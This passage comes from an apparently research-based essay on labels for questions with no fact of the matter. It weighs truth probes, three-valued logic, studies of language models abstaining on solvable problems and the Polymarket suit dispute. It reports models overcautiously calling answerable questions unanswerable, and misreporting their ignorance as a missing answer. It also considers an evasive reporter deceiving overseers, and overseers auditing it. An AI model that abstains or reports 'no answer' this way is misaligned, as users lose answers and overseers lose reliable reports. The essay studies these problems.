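| sAwMIL | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Three-label SVM, last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Mean-difference probe, last token | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The sAwMIL figures cover all test statements, including those on which it would abstain. Without those, it scores 0.99, 0.87 and 0.89.

The methods that did badly failed mostly on the invented names. On the Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters, the mean-difference probe labelled 66% of the statements about invented cities "false". On its chat version, the probe labelled 79% of them "true". Asking the model also produced errors on these statements. The chat version of Llama 3.1 was right about at least 95% of the statements on real cities, but it called 65% of the invented-city statements "false" and only 27% "neither". There is some logic to answering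 "false", since a city that does not exist is not in Marbate, but the same reasoning would make "Staakess is not located in Marbate" true, and the dataset labels that statement "neither" as well.

Most of the improvement over the older probes seems to come from giving the classifier a third label with training examples, because the simple SVM does as well as sAwMIL in the table. sAwMIL's more elaborate training helps when nobody marks where the claim ends, which matters for a reporter that has to work on ordinary text. When the probes read every token in the sentence, the SVM's average on cities drops to about 0.49, while sAwMIL's score barely changes.

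Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two. Over all statements, sAwMIL averaged 0.63 after training on cities, 0.76 after drugs and 0.81 after words. The SVM, which reads only the last token, averaged 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77, and the mean-difference probe never exceeded 0.43. So what the three-label probes learn about "neither" is not specific to one subject.

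### Truth and falsehood are not mirror images

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the weights that pick out true statements do not point in exactly the opposite direction from the weights that pick out false ones, as they would if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line. They measured the effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 when both lie on one line and 2 when they are fully independent, as 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the SVM.

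This result fits badly with earlier probes, which assume that support for a statement and support for its negation always add up to 1. Field's degrees of belief also drop that assumption, which lets them distinguish the rebuilt diamond from the possible fake. However, the third label may explain part of the result. If the statements with invented names lie to one side of the line between true and false, the "true" and "false" classifiers each have to tilt away from them, so their directions stop being opposite even if truth and falsehood do lie on a line. The result is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar statements do not lie halfway between true and false, but weaker evidence about whether truth and falsehood lie on a single line.

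The researchers also tested whether the models use the "true" direction. They cut off the last part of a statement, leaving, for example, "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the representation of the final token forwards or backwards along the direction. Then they compared how much this changed the probability of the correct ending and of a random ending. With the stronger of two shifts, the effects differed significantly in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 24 for the mean-difference probe. They tested only directions for truth, so the results don't show whether the models use a "neither" direction.

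### What "neither" means here

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the three labels by what a model has learned in training. A statement is true if its probability, given the model's knowledge, is above some threshold, and false if the probability of its negation is above a threshold. It is neither if both probabilities fall short.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. If a model has no evidence on whether a thief swapped the diamond, it might give "swapped" and "not swapped" 0.5 each, and the label is "neither". If it knows exactly how a machine rebuilt the diamond, it might give "the same" and "not the same" 0 each, as Field recommends, or 0.5 each, as some other philosophers prefer. Either way, the label is again "neither", so an overseer who sees it cannot tell whether to send for the jeweller.

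The researchers say the third label should cover names that are absent from the training data, contested claims and statements that leave something out, but they tested only the absent names. They kept to simple statements with a definite, checkable truth value. That makes sense for finding out whether a probe detects truth at all, but it leaves out every borderline case. They also gave some ambiguous statements a definite label. When cities in several countries share a name, they labeled a statement as true if it places the city in any of those countries. Libya and Lebanon each have a Tripoli, so "The city of Tripoli is located in Lebanon" counts as true, although it is false of the Libyan city.

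A probe trained on such data has probably learned to detect unfamiliar names. Staakess is both unfamiliar to the model and nonexistent, so the test can't show which of these properties the probe detects. A real village too small to appear in the training data would probably also be labeled "neither", even though anyone with a good map could answer "Is this village in France?" In that case, the label would reflect the model's ignorance, not a name that refers to nothing.

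The rebuilt diamond has neither property. Every word in "This is the same diamond as before" is familiar, the diamond exists, and the predictor has tracked each atom, so a probe that detects unfamiliarity has nothing to detect. Goloburda and colleagues found that models tend to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, so the probe could well label the statement true or false with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say researchers still need to check whether invented names are a good stand-in for ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

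Until somebody does, overseers should treat "neither" as "the model doesn't know" and keep investigating. This is also the safer mistake. If the question has no answer, the jeweller makes a wasted visit, whereas overseers who make the opposite mistake could lose the diamond.

### Reasoning with a third value

Logicians have long used a third value for more than one purpose. *K3, Ł3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE, M* (Hazen and Pelletier, 2017) lists sentences that people have wanted to call neither true nor false. One is "The present Queen of Germany is happy", which describes a queen who does not exist. Another is "That 45-year-old man is old", which is vague. The Staakess statements resemble the first, and the rebuilt diamond resembles the second.

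An overseer will often want to combine answers, for example by asking whether the diamond is gone or the camera is broken. The standard rules for doing this with three values come from the logician Stephen Kleene and are called the strong Kleene tables. N stands for the middle value.

| *p* | *q* | not *p* | *p* and *q* | *p* or *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | T | T |
| T | N | F | N | T |
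| T | F | F | F | T |
| N | T | N | N | T |
| N | N | N | N | N |
| N | F | N | F | N |
| F | T | T | F | T |
| F | N | T | F | N |
| F | F | T | F | F |

As Hazen and Pelletier explain, the tables make sense if N means "true or false, but I don't know which". If *p* is true, "*p* or *q*" is true whatever *q* is, so T combined with N gives T. If *p* is false, "*p* or *q*" is true only if *q* is, so F combined with N gives N.

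The rules go wrong when the parts of a sentence are connected. Let *p* be "the diamond is a fake", with the value N. Then "not *p*" is N, and so is "*p* or not *p*". But someone who doesn't know whether the diamond is a fake still knows that it either is or isn't. A supervaluationist also accepts "it is the same diamond or it is not", because every admissible precisification makes one half true. So the table gives the wrong value whether N stands for ignorance or for supervaluationist indeterminacy. Hazen and Pelletier note that the "I don't know which" reading works only if one ignores such connections.

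No other truth table would fix this. Suppose a reporter knows that the diamond is in box A or box B but not which. "It is in A" and "it is in B" both have the value N, but "it is in A or it is in B" should be true. "It is in A" and "the robber is left-handed" are also both N, but if the reporter knows nothing that connects them, the "or" sentence should be N. A table has to give the same output for the same two inputs, so it must get one of these cases wrong.

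In Kleene's logic, no sentence built from "not", "and" and "or" is true under all circumstances. Hazen and Pelletier quote the logician Solomon Feferman's complaint that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning" is possible in it, though they go on to look for repairs. A probe like sAwMIL can avoid part of the problem because it can classify a compound sentence from the model's representation of the whole sentence, without calculating its label from the labels of its parts. But the datasets contain no sentences with "and" or "or", and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad leave to future work the question of whether the labels of such sentences would be consistent with the labels of their parts.

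### Asking whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted

A single middle value also treats having no evidence the same as having evidence on both sides. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, distinguish these cases by asking a language model whether it can verify each claim and, in a separate question, whether it can refute it. They ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Each answer can also take a third value for failures, such as a reply that ignores the instructions. A logical reasoning program then uses the pair of answers in place of a truth value.

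Leaving failures aside, there are four possible pairs.

| Can verify? | Can refute? | Usual meaning | Could it mean "no fact"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | Only if the model has silently chosen one sense |
| No | Yes | False | Only if the model has silently chosen one sense |
| No | No | Too little information | Yes, if no sense of the words is clearly the right one |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting information | Yes, if the claim holds in one sense and fails in another |

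Allen and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim that America was discovered in 1492. According to the model's output, the claim cannot be verified because it is accurate within the history of European exploration but leaves out earlier human discovery. The output also mentions indigenous peoples and Norse explorers, but concludes that the claim cannot be refuted either, because the date is not a contradiction from a European point of view.

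Allen and colleagues take this to show that the model's knowledge is incomplete, but the problem seems to be that "discovered" can mean discovered by anyone or discovered by Europeans. The replies mention all the relevant peoples, and one more date would not settle the matter. Together, the two replies come close to a witness, since they contain one sense in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. However, a question about Staakess would presumably also get no and no, and there the model does lack information. The overseer therefore has to read the explanations to tell the two cases apart.

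The outcome depends on how strictly the model verifies claims. In the 1492 example it was strict, and declined to verify a claim that holds in only one sense. Suppose we instead asked "Is there an acceptable sense of the words in which you can verify this?" and "Is there one in which you can refute it?" An honest reporter would answer yes to both about the rebuilt diamond, because the atoms are the same and the history is broken. It would answer no to both about the possible fake, because the evidence is missing whichever acceptable sense of "fake" it uses. These more lenient questions would separate indeterminacy from ignorance, at least when the reporter knows the underlying facts.

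Hazen and Pelletier give some reason to expect people to be comfortable with a double yes. They point out that a man of medium height can seem both short and tall as easily as neither, and cite psychological studies in which people chose "both" more often than "neither" in a wide variety of cases.

The pair does not solve the problem with "*p* or not *p*". In the four-valued logic that Hazen and Pelletier describe, which adds "both" to Kleene's three values, that sentence still gets the middle value when there is no information about *p*. The logic that Allen and colleagues use also rejects the rule that every such sentence is true. An overseer would do better to ask the reporter about the whole compound sentence.

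The other problem is that a double yes can have causes unrelated to meaning, such as two cameras disagreeing or the model contradicting itself. For its answers to count as a witness, the reporter must state the two senses it relied on, so that somebody can check whether both are admissible. An evasive reporter asked about a stolen diamond would then have to name a sense of "the same diamond" that covers a glass copy, and an overseer can reject that sense without knowing anything about the theft.

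## Models that call solvable questions unanswerable

A reporter with a no-fact label does not have to name any senses of the question, so the overseer has to decide whether to believe the label without seeing them. The label is useful only if the reporter seldom gives it to clear questions. Researchers have used questions with known answers to measure how often ordinary language models make this mistake.

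Ling, Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed tests in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026). They used 1,000 logic problems, half synthetic with nonsense content and half written in everyday language. Each problem lists facts that make a conclusion either true or false. A third possible answer, "Unknown", means that the facts do not settle the conclusion. Unlike in the case of the rebuilt diamond, the reason would be missing facts rather than vague words. "Unknown" is still a claim about the question rather than about the model, and it would be wrong for all 1,000 problems.

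### Adding "Unknown" to the possible answers

Ling and colleagues tested three commercial models, none of them its maker's strongest. Each model answered the problems twice, first with only "True" and "False" as options and then with "Unknown" added.

| Problems | Model | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with "Unknown" added | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
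| Synthetic | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Synthetic | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Everyday language | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| Everyday language | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Everyday language | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On the synthetic problems, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" more often than it had answered correctly without that option. Ling and colleagues call this effect abstention inflation. They ran the models on a partner company's computers and report that performance there differs greatly from that of the public versions, so the exact percentages may not apply to those.

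The same change made little difference to 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time on any of the four sets. The models chose "Unknown" about as often when the researchers rewrote the true/false problems with options A, B and C, so the lettered format does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that "the facts don't settle it" is a natural answer to a logic problem, whereas a four-option exam question nearly always has a right answer.

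Ling and colleagues then replaced the label "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know". The models abstained about as often with each, with no significant difference in any test. This is discouraging for a design that gives those two phrases different meanings. However, each prompt offered only one of the labels, so the models never had to choose between them.

Even using the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" as labels changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstentions, whatever it is called. That is slightly too strong, because the prompt still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could infer what the third label meant. The test does show that a label's name matters little when the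 rest of the prompt supplies its meaning.

### Asking again without the option

To find out whether the models could have answered the problems they abstained on, Ling and colleagues asked them again, allowing only "True" or "False". The models got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on the synthetic problems, about the same as guessing, to 83.4%.

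They take this as evidence that abstention inflation is "a bias rather than an inability". But a score of 66% includes many lucky guesses. Suppose that a model knew the answer to a share *k* of the abandoned problems and guessed the rest. Then

0.66 = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 0.32.

Out of 100 abandoned problems, the model would have known the answer to 32 and guessed on the other 68, getting 34 of those right. Ling and colleagues do the same calculation in an appendix and conclude that the model knew the answer in roughly a third of the abstentions, which leaves about two thirds due to ignorance.

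They call 32% a strict lower bound, but that figure depends on exactly half the guesses being right. If weak hunches made the guesses 60% accurate, *k* would be only 0.15. If faulty reasoning on the problems the model didn't know made its guesses only 40% accurate, *k* would be 0.43.

The second request also helped the models by telling them to pay more attention and stating that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". A model that had just answered "Unknown" therefore got another attempt with the information that its answer was wrong.

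The first experiment allows a check without this help. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models abandoned 34.5% of the problems. If they did equally well on the remaining problems in both runs, they had originally solved about 57% (19.8/34.5) of the abandoned ones. The same formula then gives a *k* of about 0.15. So probably between a seventh and a third of the abstentions hid a known answer, and the models could do little better than guess on most of the abandoned problems.

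### Ignorance reported as a missing answer

Ling and colleagues also asked the models to choose between two explanations for why they had abstained. One was that the problem had been too difficult and the model had given up, and the other was that the question was objectively unanswerable because the information was insufficient. Every problem had an answer, but the models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set.

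Combined with the estimate of *k*, this result is worse for a no-fact label than Ling and colleagues' reading suggests. They stress that models can answer and yet deny it. But for perhaps two thirds or more of the abandoned problems, the first explanation was accurate, and the models almost never chose it. An overseer who relied on the models' explanations would have concluded that nearly all these questions had no answer.

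The test has some weaknesses. Neither explanation was accurate for a problem the model could have solved, since it was neither too difficult nor unanswerable. The first explanation also required the model to say it "gave up", which is unflattering. The earlier "Unknown" was still in the conversation, so the second explanation was the easiest way to stay consistent with it.

One published case suggests that a model can make this mistake without trying to evade the question. A synthetic problem asks whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of facts, one of which states that she is if "that greenbottle is a thirstiness". When the only options were "True" and "False", GPT-5.4-nano linked four other facts to show that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, and answered "True". When "Unknown" was also available, the model noted in its reasoning that no fact states this directly, stopped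 there, and reported that there was no proof when it had only failed to find one.

A reporter could make the same mistake about the stolen diamond. If it finds nothing clear in the predictor's information, it might report that the question has no answer when it has only failed to find one. The overseer would then skip the inspection, just as if the reporter had meant to deceive.

Models do not always describe their abstentions this way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions by models trained to say "I don't know" when a wrong answer would carry a high penalty. The models mentioned time or effort in 59% of them ("This is taking too long") and difficulty in 23% ("This is too hard for me"). They reported something like a contradiction in the problem in only 14%. These models chose their own words, whereas Ling and colleagues' models had to pick from two explanations afterward,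 which may partly explain the near-unanimous result.

### Whether the right answer survives inside the model

Ling and colleagues argue that the models work out the right answer and then override it at the last step. If so, overseers might recover the answer by reading the reasoning or the internal state. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from asking the models again.

Ling and colleagues used a second language model to identify which answer each written chain of reasoning supported. It failed to recover the correct answer from 34.4% of the chains without the "Unknown" option and from 37.0% with it. Adding the option reduced accuracy by far more than this difference, which suggests that the reasoning changed less than the final answers did. But for the problems on which the models abstained, 40.6% of the chains pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the wrong one, which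 they acknowledge is indistinguishable from an even split.

Ling and colleagues also read too much into a model's reasoning in one of their examples. The premises make Jack a wage earner and therefore human, and add that he is "either a human or a phone". The conclusion to judge is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, and the dataset's answer is "False". GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be human without being a phone, and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues treat this reasoning as having already reached "False", but it shows only that Jack need not be an iPhone.

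To show that Jack can't be an iPhone, a solver has to read "either a human or a phone" as "not both", which makes the answer "False". If the phrase allows both, Jack might be a human and an iPhone, and "Uncertain" is correct. Both readings are ordinary, so this problem comes close to having a witness. The model's reasoning mentioned neither reading, so an overseer could not have told whether its label came from insight or luck.

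To examine the model's internal state, Ling and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the representation at each earlier layer to show which words are most probable at that point. They tested three versions of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When the prompt offered "Unknown", the probability of that word rose sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers.

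This fits the idea of a late override, but some rise was to be expected because the comparison prompt never mentioned the word. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the middle layers favoured "True" or "False". They infer mainly from the models' success when asked again that the right answer survives there.

### Training, difficulty and size

The rise in the last layers was largest in the version of Olmo-3 that had gone through instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good replies. It was less than half as large in the version without further training, and tiny in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Ling and colleagues also compared the tuned and untuned versions of four Gemma models. In the two smallest, tuning improved accuracy but also made the models choose "Unknown" more often. On the synthetic problems, each point of accuracy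 gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of additional false abstention. This side effect mostly disappeared in the two largest models.

Ling and colleagues suggest that the cause is training examples that don't show why a reply abstains. A reply that abstains because a question has no answer looks the same as one that abstains because the question is too hard, and both get the same approval, so the model never learns to tell them apart. This is a conjecture, since they did not inspect the training data. Overseers would make the same mistake with a reporter if they rewarded "no answer" without knowing why the reporter gave it.

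The models abstained more on problems with more reasoning steps (rank correlation 0.32), but the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on problems of one to three steps. Making the outputs more random raised the abstention rate by at most 7.4 points, and moving "Unknown" within the list changed it by at most 4.1 points.

The abstentions were also persistent. When Ling and colleagues repeated the test three times on the abandoned problems, the models abstained all three times on about two thirds of them. The researchers would have expected 8.2% if each abstention were independent and happened at the model's usual rate. This difference rules out random noise but not ignorance, since a model would also fail repeatedly on problems it couldn't solve.

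The label was still informative. On 600 further problems whose correct answer is "Unknown", the models chose it 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on the solvable ones. How far an overseer can trust it depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If half of all questions have no answer, about 71% of the "Unknown" labels are correct. If only 50 questions out of 1,000 have no answer, the models would label about 43 of these "Unknown", along with about 328 of the 950 solvable ones, so only about one label in nine would be correct. Questions like the one about the rebuilt diamond are probably rare among those people would ask a reporter, so the second case is more realistic.

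### Confidence and the threshold for abstaining

Other experiments support the view that many abstentions reflect real uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. They then repeated the questions, warning that some might have no correct option and adding a fifth option for those cases. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and chose the fifth option for the other 56.6%, although every question had a correct answer.

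The earlier calculation also applies here. Accuracy fell by 33.7 points, so GPT-4o had originally answered roughly 60% of the abandoned questions correctly. If it guesses among four options when it doesn't know the answer, *k* is about 0.46. If it can usually rule out two of the options, a guess is right half the time and *k* is about 0.19.

Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, before abstaining was possible, predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. When the researchers changed an internal direction linked to confidence in Gemma 3, the abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. *No Answer Needed* (2025) likewise found that "I don't know" replies fall at the low end of an internal direction that predicts whether a model will answer correctly.

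So a model's abstentions depend on its confidence and on a threshold, which prompting and training can raise or lower. Neither the confidence nor the threshold has much to do with whether a question has an answer. The fifth option in Kumaran and colleagues' test was for questions without a correct answer, but GPT-4o chose it when it was not confident enough.

The threshold varies widely between current models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. Each question appeared once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place.

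| Model | Abstained, correct answer listed | Abstained, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average. If the correct answer is missing from half of the questions, about 54% of ChatGPT Astra's abstentions fall on that half, so a user can infer almost nothing from an abstention about whether the answer is there. Astra was the most accurate of the eight models when it answered, so its caution had some value. No Arctic expert checked the questions, and some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

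These two studies also show that the effect can occur with multiple-choice questions, although Ling and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. Both used harder questions, and Kumaran and colleagues also used a prompt that encouraged caution.

Some tests have found the opposite problem, that models answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 datasets, found that training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) found that leading models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question. However, a benchmark that only sorts questions into answerable and unanswerable can reward the wrong habit. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has no category for solvable problems beyond a model's reach, and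 that the paper's own trained model answers "I don't know" to those as well.

### Labels that require a reason

Models use a no-answer label more accurately when they have to state what is wrong with the question. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. One problem in each pair is valid, and the other contains a number or an assumption that makes it physically impossible, such as a gauge reading that contradicts the forces on a beam. Fourteen models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

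The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones. The only reason in its output each time was the difficulty of calculating by hand, so "cannot solve" always referred to its own inability. The other 13 models seldom rejected valid problems, and 275 of their 279 rejections identified the flaw that the researchers had planted.

Yang and Wang later retested four Claude models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and required them to give the type of defect and a reason. Claude Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of the 30 impossible problems to rejecting all of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. Opus 4.8 solved 19 instead of 24, though it wrongly rejected only two valid problems, up from zero.

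A stated flaw helps the overseer because somebody can check it. Yang and Wang, for example, had solvers that could check whether a beam would lift off its support. The corresponding reason for calling a question indeterminate is a witness, which no solver can check.

Developers can also train a model to use two separate labels. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, taught small Qwen models to output "unsolvable" for problems that contain a contradiction and "beyond my capabilities" for problems that are too hard for them, and penalized them for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of solvable ones, up from 43.4%. On two kinds of puzzle not included in its training, detection rose from 69.0% to 87.0% for one and from zero to only 15.8%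 for the other.

This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to distinguish the two labels. It relied on puzzles that a program can prove unsolvable, and on mathematics problems in which another model had inserted a contradiction. Overseers have no such program for questions about diamonds, so they would have to supply the correct labels themselves.

### Asking again as an audit

Ling and colleagues' second request suggests a way to audit a reporter. Overseers include some clear questions whose answers they know, and note which of these the reporter labels as having no answer. They then ask those questions again, allowing only "yes" or "no". If the reporter is right much more often than chance, it had information that it did not report.

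The audit needs many questions because a reporter that guesses gets at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, but at least 66 out of 100 right only about 0.1% of the time. The overseers should also ask in a new conversation and in neutral words, because a hint that the question has an answer can raise the score.

Wording can greatly raise or lower a model's abstention rate. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model's rate rose by 41.3 points when the user insisted that it confirm a claim, while another's fell by 31.9 points when the claim appeared as a confident statement in an earlier assistant turn.

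The audit cannot settle any single case. A "yes" or "no" about the rebuilt diamond does not show that the question had an answer, because a reporter that has to choose will pick one. Asking several times does not help much, since models tend to keep to one reading of a question. The overseers cannot score replies to questions that are clear but hard, so they can only assume that the reporter treats these questions like the ones they planted.

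A score near 50% is ambiguous too. The reporter may not know the answers, or it may know them and answer at random when it has to choose. Overseers who penalise a reporter for doing well in the audit would train it to answer at random even when it knows the answers.

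## A betting market that offered "unknown" as an outcome

Language models often choose a no-answer option for questions that have answers. In 2025, people on a betting market traded $242 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit. This was a real borderline case, and the market offered a similar option, "unknown", but bettors almost never chose it.

### Whether the outfit was a suit

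Polymarket is a website where people trade shares in the outcomes of future events. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "No" share pays $1 if it doesn't. The market "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" opened on May 22, 2025. Zelenskyy had worn military-style clothes instead of formal suits since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

On June 24, Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers that seemed to be made from the same fabric. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the BBC and the New York Post called the outfit a suit, though its shape was less traditional than that of a classic Western suit. Peaster (2025) reports in *Polymarket's Suit Saga* that Derek Guy, a menswear expert, went through the history of the garment and concluded that the outfit met the strict technical definition of a suit but didn't look like what most people expect.

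Guy's opinion amounts to witness testimony. The technical and popular definitions of the word are both acceptable, and they give opposite answers. More evidence would not have helped, because anyone could look at the photographs.

### Who decides, and the four possible answers

Polymarket leaves such decisions to UMA, a blockchain system with its own token. A user proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the proposal stands unless somebody posts a bond to dispute it within a set time. UMA then holds a vote on the disputed proposal among people who have staked, or locked up, their tokens in the system, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to November 2025, or about 1%.

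Voters choose between four answers, which UMA's *Polymarket* page defines as follows.

| Answer | When voters should choose it | Payment per "Yes" share | Payment per "No" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The answer is no | $0 | $1 |
| Yes | The answer is yes | $1 | $0 |
| Unknown / 50-50 | The deadline has passed, and nobody can determine the answer | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Too early | The deadline has not passed, and the question may still get an answer | None yet | None yet |

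Only the first three end the market. After "Too early", the question waits for a new proposal.

UMA's example of a question for "Unknown" is "Was the weather nice on January 6th, 2022?" Since "nice" is vague, the option covers borderline cases. But it also covers clear questions for which the evidence is missing, so it would give the same result for the possibly fake diamond and the rebuilt one.

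An "Unknown" result also has winners and losers. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, "Yes" shares in the suit market never traded above 20 cents in the final days. Someone who bought "Yes" at 20 cents would have gained 30 cents per share from an "Unknown" result, and someone who bought "No" at 80 cents would have lost 30 cents per share.

### Three votes

Users disputed three proposals, and the voters rejected "Yes" each time by almost the same margin.

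| Date of dispute | Too early | No | Yes | Unknown / 50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | 92.74% | none | 7.26% | none |
| June 30 | 93.76% | 0.24% | 6.00% | none |
| July 4 | 1.30% | 93.25% | 5.44% | 0.02% |

The market resolved to "No" on July 8. Under UMA's guidance, "Unknown" was not a proper choice until the third vote, because the deadline had not passed at the time of the first two. But "Too early" was already a judgment about the outfit, because if voters had thought Zelenskyy wore a suit on June 24, the answer would have been "Yes" at once. Polymarket Guide therefore labels this option "No Suit Yet". By July, a voter who chose "Unknown" would have contradicted two earlier decisions.

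The percentages represent few people. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* reported that fewer than ten holders supplied nearly all of the roughly 18 million tokens in the dispute. Of that total, 0.02% is about 3,600 tokens, which one small holder could own.

### What a voter loses by leaving the majority

UMA's *FAQs* describe two kinds of pay. Everyone who stakes tokens earns new ones, at a rate of about 17% a year, however they vote. Each vote also moves tokens between voters. Those who choose a losing option, or don't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake, and the winners share the lost tokens:

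gain of a winning voter = tokens lost by all others × (voter's own stake / total winning stake)

UMA has no independent answer to compare the votes with. An option wins if holders of at least 65% of the staked tokens choose it, and UMA counts a vote as "incorrect" if it differs from the winning option. UMA says that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority".

Consider a voter with 10,000 tokens in the last dispute. Choosing "Unknown" cost 10 tokens, while choosing "No" earned about 0.7, leaving aside what absent voters lost. Before the result, suppose this voter gave "Unknown" a probability *p* of winning and "No" a probability of 1 − *p*. Ignoring the small gains, the expected losses were:

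- for a vote for "Unknown", 10 × (1 − *p*) tokens
- for a vote for "No", 10 × *p* tokens

"Unknown" was therefore the better vote only if *p* was above one half. The voter's own opinion of the outfit affects the calculation only as a clue to what other voters think.

The same incentive would have favoured "Unknown" if everyone had expected it to win. UMA's system relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose independently because each expects the others to choose it. Voters cannot see each other's votes until voting closes, and according to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, the theory is that they are most likely to agree on the truth. This works well when the answer is obvious, as with the winner of a football match, but in a borderline case voters need some other clue, such as an earlier ruling. "Unknown" is at a disadvantage because most questions have an answer, so voters have little reason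 to expect others to choose it.

The 65% threshold adds to the pressure. If a fifth of the stake had gone to "Unknown" and another fifth to "Yes", "No" would have had at most 60%, and no answer would have won. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the question then moves to another round, and after four failed rounds voters can delete it.

Still, the penalty for one vote is small. Basic pay is 17% a year, so a voter would have to lose about 170 times in a year to cancel it. Voters with 5.44% of the votes accepted the same penalty to vote "Yes", though some of them may have held "Yes" shares. So the penalty alone does not explain why almost nobody chose "Unknown".

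UMA argues that its main protection is the value of its token, which would collapse if voters corrupted a result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* adds that every holder gains when people trust the system, and so has a reason to vote for the true answer. This gives voters a good reason not to lie about a football score, but it gives them less guidance when there is no true answer, and may simply encourage them to be consistent.

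*SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, questions the incentives because voters gain by agreeing with the majority, which does not always mean reporting the truth. Voters may also be afraid to oppose large holders who publicly commit to a wrong answer. The survey found that 13 wallets controlled over 65% of votes, enough to decide a result. Some bettors accused large holders of rigging the suit vote, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported no proof of manipulation.

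### The written rule and the May precedent

The voters may have just applied the market's rule. *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, an anonymous dossier by the losing side, reproduces the rule in full. The market would end as "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed Zelenskyy wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, and otherwise as "No". The source for deciding this was to be "a consensus of credible reporting".

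Because of the word "otherwise" in the rule, a voter who thought the reports did not amount to a consensus had to vote "No", whether or not the outfit was a suit. This works like the burden of proof in court, where a judge can acquit without deciding that the accused is innocent. On this reading, voters did not have to decide the borderline case, and "Unknown" had almost no use in this market.

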